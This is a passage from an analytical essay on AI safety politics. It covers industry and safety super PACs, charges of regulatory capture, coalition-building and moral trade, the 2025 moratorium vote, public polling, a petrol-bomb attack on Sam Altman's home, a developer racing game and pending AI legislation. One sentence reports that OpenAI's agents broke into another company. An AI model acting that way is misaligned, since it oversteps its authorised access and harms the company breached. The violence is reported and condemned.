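Leading the Future made Bores its first target in November 2025. According to *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), Bores was far from the favourite then, and the attack boosted Bores's campaign. In its advertisements, the network mostly avoided arguing for light regulation. It attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a software company that serves US immigration enforcement, although one of Palantir's founders was a donor to Leading the Future. In another advertisement, it brought up past support from the convicted fraudster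 Sam Bankman-Fried and asked whether this was who should be "shaping AI safety for our kids". A rival group of rich donors was using the same suspicion that Ngo had described about whose values would prevail.

Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost his bid for Congress in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not give Leading the Future an opponent of regulation. It is also unclear whether the group's $8 million decided the result. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that Lasher was the presumptive nominee from the start. If so, Public First's $15 million may have lifted Bores to second place without being enough for him to win.

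The victory also provoked a backlash. Public First Action raised $20 million in the ten days around the primary, which its organisers credited to anger at the industry's spending. Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and the network's only named Democratic donor later said he would not give again. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

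Leicht argues that if AI safety money flows through a few similar organisations, opponents can easily identify them, raise money against them and cancel out their efforts at a fraction of the cost. Such fights also frighten politicians away from AI altogether. Leicht recommends many separate funds with different politics, while admitting that this may look elitist. Separate funds would make AI safety harder to attack as one faction's project, but they would not resolve Cremer and Kemp's objection, because rich donors would still be choosing which ideas politicians hear.

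### What the results can show

Much of the gap between Leading the Future's 85% success rate and Public First's 59% may come from the choice of candidates. In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. As a hypothetical example, if a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 40% chance, about 41 of the 48, or 85%, should win even if its money makes no difference.

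The same was true of Fairshake in 2024. It also backed the winner in 85% of the races where it spent at least $100,000 (52 of 61), but politicians feared it more for helping to defeat a few prominent critics of cryptocurrency, such as Senator Sherrod Brown, than for that percentage.

Party also affected the results. Democrats won decisively across the country, and most of the Republicans backed by either network in close races lost. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler interpret the results as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night. But many of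 them also had reasons to vote against Republicans that had nothing to do with AI, and the vote totals are not enough to isolate AI's effect.

Money probably matters most in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. Public First spent more than $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who helps lead the House Democrats' commission on AI. She won her primary narrowly, so even a small effect could have decided the race, but nobody knows what the result would have been without the money.

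Helping a candidate win does not guarantee their support, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulation. Access to lawmakers may still help the industry a lot, because a bill needs to pass both houses of Congress and get the president's signature, and opponents can stop it at any of these stages.

The elections partly support Ngo's second claim. Leading the Future's bid for power produced a rival network and then helped to fund it. But much of the opposition was to what the industry wanted. Voters worried about jobs and data centres, and two legislators who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats with Public First's help. If people resisted all power-seeking equally, Public First's technology money should have hurt these candidates too. Similarly,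 investors with billions of dollars in AI companies would have had reason to fight state regulation even if safety advocates had never sought influence.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets the government to write or enforce rules for its benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing it by frightening people. On this view, warnings about catastrophe help a rich company by building support for requirements that it can afford but that would ruin a smaller one.

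Some of the policies Anthropic asks for would help it against Chinese competitors, including tighter chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Anthropic also wants the law to require outside evaluation and strong security. It already pays for both, so such a law would cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. Its leaked draft bill would also have overridden much state law, as the rest of the industry wanted.

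Anthropic denies the charge. When it announced its first donation, Anthropic (2026) said that good regulation would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 fits this description because its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This threshold protects small companies, but not a challenger that has just grown large enough to threaten the leaders. Anthropic has also asked for governments to be able to block dangerous models, including its own, which is a risky request to make of an administration that has excluded it from defence work.

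Leading the Future's donors could face similar suspicion, since a single, lenient national rule would protect their investments from stricter state laws. Leicht reports that safety groups described one federal bill as industry capture because it would have overridden state laws.

It is too early to say whether the new state laws have reduced competition, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. Outsiders can learn more by asking who gains from each rule than by examining motives, since a sincere company and a self-interested one would support many of the same rules. Anthropic would profit from stricter chip controls even if AI turned out to be harmless, but it would have little to gain from a regulator that could block its next model.

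The charge is weaker against advocates who own no part of an AI company. But Leicht expects employees of AI companies to become major donors to safety campaigns once they can sell their shares, and Anthropic is already listed. Much of the money for restraining AI companies may soon come from people whose wealth depends on those companies' success.

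## Coalitions of groups with different aims

Unions, churches, parents' groups and AI researchers have all campaigned for limits on AI, often for different reasons. A broad coalition spreads influence among its members instead of giving it to one company or donor. But its members may oppose each other on almost everything else, so they need a reason to cooperate and a way to stay together once they have to agree on details.

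### Why opponents can both gain

Ordinary trade works because people want different things. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) points out that people with different moral views can trade too. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and does not think animals matter. Victoria offers to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. Both make a small sacrifice and think the world is better for it.

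Even direct opponents can trade. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The donations would roughly cancel out, so both would prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. This can work even if they are overconfident and each thinks their own side uses money twice as well as the other. Each would then value the two opposed donations the same as $500 for their own side, so they should still trade if both think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

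By the same reasoning, the two AI networks in the Bores primary could each have given $8 million to a charity they both liked, which would have left Public First about $7 million ahead. In 2012, a website called Repledge tried to arrange such deals between Republican and Democratic donors, but it closed before any took place, apparently because of unresolved questions about campaign finance law.

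Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria needs to know that Paul is keeping his promise, which she can check now and then. She also needs to know that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, and Paul himself may not be sure of that. Legislators who trade votes can at least see how the others voted, and they need to trust each other only until both votes are over.

Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, applies the idea to two groups racing to control the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to end suffering in the wild even if most habitats disappear. Each group has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50 from the race. But the welfarists might agree to remove only the animals that matter least to the ecologists, such as insects that larger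 animals do not depend on. If both groups value this outcome at 60, both should accept the compromise.

Whether people accept a deal depends on how likely they think they are to win without one. Suppose that a fight over an AI law destroys 10% of the value at stake, and that a deal would give each side 70% of its aims. A side that thinks it has a 50% chance of winning expects 45% from the fight (half of the remaining 90%), so it accepts the deal, while a side that thinks it has an 80% chance expects 72% and refuses. A side does better to accept, by its own estimate, if it puts its chance of winning below about 78%.

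If both sides believe they have an 80% chance of winning, they will fight, although at least one of them must be wrong. If their real chances are even, each loses 25 percentage points by refusing the deal. They would take the deal if fighting destroyed 15% of the value, because a side that was 80% confident of winning would then expect only 68%.

Tomasik gives other reasons why deals fail. Each side may bluff about its strength. People who regard an issue as sacred become less willing to compromise when offered money, though they may accept a concession on another sacred issue. Some people would rather have a 50% chance of everything than a guaranteed half, including any AI developer who thinks second place is worth nothing. Econlib (2009) published the objection that some people may be better at fighting than at bargaining, and that one such person is enough to start a fight.

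Tomasik also accepts that a compromise favours whoever was more likely to win, so weak groups cannot make up for their lack of power by bargaining. A few hundred people who worry about extinction have little to offer a senator unless they find allies.

### One policy, several reasons

Some allies can cooperate without trading concessions, as when a utilitarian and a Hindu both promote vegetarianism. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, wanted this kind of cooperation between AI researchers who concentrated on existing harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who concentrated on the dangers of much more advanced systems. They borrowed a concept from constitutional law, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do without settling why. Such agreements suit urgent problems where the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon.

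For example, both groups could support limits on AI that secretly manipulates what citizens believe. One group would want to protect privacy and political freedom now, while the other would want to keep a future government from using such tools to make its values permanent.

Stix and Maas argue that policymakers listen more to a united field. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few concrete goals, and their work helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting those defences. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and may have missed their chance to shape policy. It is hard to know from a few chosen examples how often unity helps.

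Stix and Maas also warn that allies who have not discussed their reasons do not know when they will stop agreeing. A quick agreement may end a debate that would have led everyone to a better policy. Worst of all, the allies may agree only on something vague, such as "responsible AI development", which hides their differences and changes nothing. Stix and Maas therefore recommend agreeing on specific measures, such as a certificate that requires named safety tests.

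### The vote on state AI laws

In 2025 Republican leaders added a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI to President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate version forced states to choose between enforcing their AI laws and receiving federal money for broadband. The ban was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). The White House and Republican leaders in both houses also supported it, arguing that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China.

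The opposition was unusually broad. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and think tanks from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Demand Progress, a technology policy nonprofit, brought together more than 140 civil society groups, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Unions and religious organisations joined too, as Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports. Their reasons differed:

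| Opponents | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|
| State officials, including Republican governors | Residents would lose protection while Congress did nothing |
| Conservative activists | Technology companies had suppressed speech and did not deserve an "AI amnesty" |
| Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican | States were protecting children, privacy and copyright |
| Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat | States could act against robocalls and deepfakes |
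| Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican | Nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years |

Blackburn first negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican behind the ban. It would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. She then abandoned it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) quotes her as saying that Congress could not block the states until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy. On the night of 30 June she joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision, and by morning the Senate had agreed, 99 to 1.

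Her change of mind fits the logic of compromise, because a deal looks worse to people who have started to expect victory. The size of the majority is less informative. Cruz himself voted to delete the ban, so many of the 99 senators were probably accepting defeat rather than voting from conviction. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) gives much of the credit to conservatives who had spent weeks wearing down Republican support. One of them, Mike Davis, urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators.

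Only Greene's reason comes close to a worry about existential risk, and the campaign's leaders mostly cared about something else. But people with that worry still gained a great deal from the vote, since California passed SB 53 later the same year.

The victory soon needed defending. *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that House leaders considered adding the ban to the annual defence bill in November 2025. That attempt failed too. In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws and again threatened some of the broadband money. Early in 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, had to give up an AI transparency bill after the White House sent a one-line memo against it, as NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reports. Ninety-nine senators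 had voted to protect the right of states to pass such laws, but their vote did not save this bill.

In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress for a national law that would override many state laws, this time with promises about children and electricity prices. Blackburn called the plan a roadmap and welcomed the administration to the discussion, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). This was consistent with her earlier position, since she had opposed overriding state laws only until Congress protected children. Other members of the 2025 coalition want states to keep their powers permanently, but the coalition did not need to settle that difference to defeat the ban.

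### Two declarations

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Max Tegmark chairs, has organised two declarations to unite people who rarely agree. In October 2025 it published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably.

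Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* names the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories, along with Bannon, the retired US military chief Mike Mullen, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people had signed and calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

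The signatories had different reasons for signing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, emphasised the risk of extinction and saw the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt was angry about AI that imitates people and preys on children. The institute invited conservative commentators partly to reach Trump's supporters, while his staff were trying to remove limits on AI.

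The 30-word statement was easy to agree on because it did not settle three hard questions that anyone drafting a law has to answer: who decides when scientists have reached a consensus, how much public support is enough, and how to recognise a system that is getting close to superintelligence.

In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a British member of Parliament, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced one in the United States. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* cites these bills and the statement as evidence of growing political momentum. Andrea Miotti, who wrote it, runs ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban. It is hard to say how much the statement contributed, because OpenAI's agents had also broken into another company that summer, and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning.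 A few legislators can also propose a bill without majority support.

People who fear superintelligence have since asked for different things. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a pledge led by online creators with more than 300 million subscribers, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. Miotti thinks merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction.

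The institute's second declaration, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, covers much more. Several groups wrote it in a series of workshops, approved it at a meeting in New Orleans on 26–28 January 2026, and published it on 4 March. It contains 33 principles, the number Hardin (2026) gives in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, although Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports 34.

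The American Federation of Teachers, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it. So did the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America, PauseAI and ControlAI. Bannon and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader signed as individuals.

The principles look like the result of a moral trade. Religious conservatives got one on protecting families and faith communities, unions got one on sharing the wealth that AI creates, and parents' groups got several on children and chatbots. People worried about existential risk got principles calling for an off-switch for powerful systems and for a ban on superintelligence, the latter in almost the same words as the October statement. By accepting the other groups' concerns, each group could put its own in front of their members.

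No frontier AI company is among the organisations that endorsed the declaration, and one of its principles is that AI companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them. This distance from the industry protects the coalition from the suspicion of regulatory capture that Anthropic's proposals attract. But the signatories may know less about what developers can do. For example, one principle forbids designing systems that can improve themselves autonomously, but companies already use AI for much of the work of building successor systems, so someone would have to decide when that work counts as autonomous self-improvement.

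The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) commits its signatories only to the "spirit" of its principles. Some principles are specific enough to become law, such as labels on AI-generated content and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Others would cause disagreement as soon as anyone tried to apply them. A union and a conservative think tank can both agree that people should share broadly in the benefits of AI, but oppose each other on any tax to achieve this. The Project Liberty Institute noted when it signed that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work.

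The practical results so far have been modest. In March 2026 Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. The institute also planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in five states. In September, world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. The institute's president welcomed this but said the urgency required "practical solutions" (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*), a point that could also be made to the people who met in New Orleans.

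### What voters support

The Future of Life Institute commissioned an online survey of 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. *New Poll* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reports that 80% preferred the institute's vision of AI and 10% preferred the alternative. Support for the institute's vision was 73% among people who voted for Trump in 2024 and 89% among those who voted for Kamala Harris.

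The wording of the two options matters a lot. In the popular option, AI serves people rather than replacing them, humans stay in charge, children and privacy are protected, and companies are accountable for the harm they cause. In the other, progress is fast, there are few heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and testing, and markets decide what works. Someone who cared only about children would probably choose the first, whatever they thought about superintelligence.

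A separate, more useful question asked whether governments should prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it is safe. 69% agreed, 9% disagreed and 22% had no clear view. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the institute had reported 64% agreement in October 2025. The difference is small enough to be chance. The question also mentions no downsides, such as losing new medicines or letting China get ahead, and some people might change their answer if it did.

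An NBC exit poll in November 2026, which had no such sponsor, found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. This measures how much people care, which the institute's poll does not. But it would count a voter angry about electricity bills near a data centre the same as one who feared extinction. Gallup's finding that 80% of adults wanted safety rules even if they slowed development is better evidence of support for regulation, because Gallup mentioned a drawback.

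Fear of extinction does not drive most public concern about AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation. The foundation later endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, so it had no obvious reason to understate concern about existential risk. Most Americans want regulation, but a politician could satisfy many of them with rules on chatbots and data centres that do nothing about loss of control.

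### Whether to build a mass movement

That mismatch is central to Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), which argues that AI safety advocates should not try to create a popular movement, even though much of the public is already on their side.

Supporters of a movement need a demand that stays the same, but good AI policy keeps changing. Leicht thinks that if people had rallied behind a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, or a rule based on the computing power used in training, their demand would be unworkable by now. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with very different motives behind one lasting goal, but AI safety has no equivalent goal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, whereas AI safety campaigners have no visible measure of whether the risk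 of extinction is falling.

Other causes could then take over the movement. To attract large numbers, organisers would have to appeal to people who are worried about jobs, the environment or rich technology companies. Those people would stay, and their demands are easier to explain than demands about misaligned AI. The movement might end up winning laws that satisfy the public's wish for regulation without making AI much safer.

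Leicht also fears that a movement would look fake. He thinks the Senate rejected the ban on state laws because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If wealthy AI safety donors had been paying to build a movement on the populist right, supporters of the ban could have dismissed the phone calls as the work of a lobby, even those from people who would have called anyway. Officials in the Trump administration were already watching who funded AI safety groups.

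Experts could suffer too, because most politicians know little about the AI safety field and its noisiest members can shape their view of everyone else in it. Leicht gives the example of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had given money to AI safety work and whose fraud conviction harmed people who had nothing to do with the fraud.

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First considers this an attempt to avoid politics. He told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI sooner or later, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. AI companies have far more money than safety advocates, and better arguments will not make up the difference. McCoy thinks advocates can match the industry's power only by joining forces with people who are angry about surveillance and AI's effects on jobs and children. He attributes those problems to a few executives and investors having enormous power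 and nobody to restrain them.

John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, also thinks campaigners have to "take side roads" to reach people. Low turnout at a more direct protest gives his view some support. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

The risk of capture depends partly on what unites a group. PauseAI's US branch welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they support a pause. Unlike a movement based on a general feeling about technology companies, it is united by a specific demand, which follows Stix and Maas's advice to agree on a measure and leave the reasons open. But Leicht's first objection applies to it, because the group cannot easily change a demand that is the only thing its members share.

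Both sides can cite the 2025 Senate vote as evidence. Leicht is right that it helped for senators to hear from governors and conservative activists who had no connection with AI safety, and that PauseAI's contribution was small. But Demand Progress had organised over a hundred groups and Davis had asked viewers to call, so the opposition was far from spontaneous. The groups seem to have mattered because they existed before the campaign and spoke for people with interests of their own. That is a reason to work with unions, churches and parents' organisations, as McCoy suggests, and a reason not to pay to create new ones.

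Leicht's alternative is close to this. He would support narrow groups with their own members and issues, such as Encode, which represents young people and has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Similar groups could campaign on jobs or copyright. Encode has also endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, so a group can keep its own identity and still join a broad alliance. McCoy and Leicht still disagree about who should lead. McCoy would let the most affected people set the priorities, but Leicht worries that existential risk would then disappear from the agenda.

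### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a document in his bag with the names and addresses of other AI executives. He had written about existential risk, and over about two years he had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Within two days, police arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to the first man, for shooting at the house.

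People who work on AI safety quickly condemned the attack, but many social media users cheered it. Transformer's article argues that political organising might give angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of climate campaigning have not led to the kind of violence one might expect if warnings of disaster reliably radicalised people. This is some comfort, but the climate movement's history cannot show how people will react to the claim that a few named executives may soon kill everyone.

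Researchers use the term "radical flank" for the most confrontational part of a movement. Social Change Lab, which studies protest, looked at Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. Most of the public disliked the tactic, and the group said it had failed. But according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the researchers credit it with making insulation a much more prominent issue, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. Cathy Rogers, who worked on Social Change Lab's report about AI, warns that violence can instead discredit the whole movement.

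Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, provided that the public sees them as clearly separate. He doubts that AI safety groups could keep that separation, since many share donors. Some have tried to keep it. PauseAI does not let its members do anything illegal. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman just over two weeks after hiring him, after clips appeared of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the language.

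The research on blocked roads is weak evidence about the effects of petrol bombs, and no study has measured how the April attack affected support for AI regulation. Voters were still deeply suspicious of AI in November, so the attack did not turn the public towards the industry. It may still have made politicians or company employees less willing to meet campaigners, which an opinion poll would not show.

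### From blocking a bill to keeping a law

Broad coalitions have been most successful at blocking legislation. In July 2025 and again in December, opponents kept a ban on state AI laws out of bills that Congress was almost certain to pass. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* describes a third attempt in spring 2026. Opponents of a bill need to agree only that it is bad. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can usually stop one.

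A coalition that wants to pass a law has to agree on every part of it. Suppose that five groups each have a 3% chance of finding any given provision unacceptable, and that their objections are independent. The chance that all five will accept a bill is 86% if it has one provision (0.97^5) and 22% if it has ten (0.97^50). Groups can improve the odds by each accepting a provision they dislike in return for one they want, but that requires the trust that Ord considers scarce.

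This helps explain why coalitions have passed mainly narrow laws. In Texas, Republicans and Democrats both supported a law that took effect in 2026 and forbids developing AI that encourages people to kill themselves. Few people of any political view would defend such a system. Congress has passed nothing comparable on frontier AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft by a Republican and a Democrat that combined outside audits of the largest developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. The audits would please many people who worry about catastrophe, but critics said the freeze covered the part of the process that matters most for safety. In December Fiefia, the Utah legislator, objected to a three-year override of state laws in the proposed Frontier AI Act, saying that "three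 years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

Passing a bill in the new Congress will still take votes from both parties. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 usually needed, and Trump can veto whatever passes. The Republicans who helped to defeat the ban in 2025 are the obvious people to ask, but most of them opposed it to protect children and the powers of the states. A bill about superintelligence would also have to offer them something on those subjects.

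A state can also weaken a law after passing it. Colorado adopted a detailed AI act in 2024. The federal Justice Department and xAI sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a version based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC as saying that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Most members of a broad coalition have other work to return to, so they are less able to follow such a dispute for years than companies that can pay lawyers to do it.

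Some movements have lasted long enough to succeed. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, takes hope from the campaign against slavery, which combined lobbying in Parliament with growing popular support and defeated a trade that was deeply embedded in the economy. But that campaign took much longer than the few years in which some campaigners expect dangerous AI. It needed 20 years from the founding of its main committee in 1787 to abolish the British slave trade, and about three more decades to end slavery itself.

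## National laws and international agreements

Campaigning for a law is also a way of seeking power, and the law may let an official shut down a company's main product. But the legislature can revoke that power, courts can review its use, and the same rules apply to every developer above a given threshold.

Governments sometimes act without those safeguards. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to give officials access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that the final order rules out mandatory licensing. But in the same month the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.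 Congress had passed no AI law saying when officials could do this, whether they had to treat competitors the same way, or how a company could appeal. A law that settled these questions would limit the government's power over developers as well as add to it.

### A game with two developers

Suppose that two developers each choose whether to race or to slow down enough for safety research to keep up. The numbers below are invented and show how much one developer values each outcome:

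| This developer's choice | The other slows | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Race, with no penalty | 5 | 2 |
| Race, with a penalty for breaking an agreement that the other keeps | 3 | 2 |

Without a penalty, each developer does better by racing, because it gets 5 rather than 4 if the other slows and 2 rather than 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2, although they would each get 4 if both slowed. A careful developer can't fix this by slowing alone to set an example, because it would get 0 while its competitor got 5. In October 2026, Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, similarly blamed the weakness of voluntary safeguards on the profit motive and "a collective action problem" (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*).

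The penalty changes the best choice but does not guarantee a good result. If the other developer slows with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. So two developers that distrust each other will still race, even though both would do better if both slowed.

Trust is harder to achieve when there are more developers. If a developer has four competitors and each is independently 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all four do is about 66%.

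Under a general law, a developer doesn't have to guess what the others will do, because it is penalised for racing even if everyone else races too. Any penalty worth more than 2 points then makes slowing the better choice in both columns. Such a law can also restrain the developers Karnofsky worries about, who don't think the race is dangerous. One of them might value a shared slowdown at only 1, less than the 2 it gets from a shared race. It would not want to join any agreement, but a penalty of more than 4 points would still make it slow down.

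### Verification and conditional promises

A developer that might not get caught will discount the penalty. To lower the expected value of racing by 2 points, a penalty must be 4 points if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 10 points if they catch a fifth. Better inspection can therefore replace very large fines, which legislatures may be unwilling to set or courts unwilling to impose.

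Under a conditional commitment, the penalty for cheating is that the other developer starts racing too. Suppose that the payoffs in the table arrive every month and that each developer promises to go slowly for a year as long as the other does. A developer that keeps the promise gets 48 points over the year. One that cheats from the start gets 5 points a month until the other notices, and 2 a month once both are racing. If the cheating goes unnoticed for *k* months, the cheater gets 24 + 3*k* points, which is more than 48 only if *k* is more than 8. Inspections every month or two would therefore be enough to make cheating from the start a bad idea.

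Cheating becomes more tempting if a few months of it could win the race for good. A developer close to recursive self-improvement might expect to win this way, so inspectors would have to watch its work continuously. The promise also weakens towards the end of the year, when a developer that cheats has few months left to lose.

Companies may also need the government's permission to make such promises. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei calls some of the coordination he wants between them "legally challenging". Competition law is probably the main obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products can violate it.

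### Laws already passed

Besides requiring a safety framework, California's SB 53 makes large frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

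Neither state law gives officials the power to stop a dangerous model. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for a repeat violation. At its April 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue about every 18 minutes. These laws can still affect a company by exposing its conduct to customers, investors and legislators, but the fines alone would hardly change its choice in the game.

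The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $30 billion, the maximum is $900 million, or about 11 days' revenue. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. But the Act mostly covers models that companies put on that market, so it gives the Commission much less power over a model that an American company uses only internally.

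### The bills before Congress

The best-known federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, began as part of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They split it into 11 bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). They introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contains the draft's safety provisions, on 23 July.

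WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes that version as letting the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

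The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, is the strictest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

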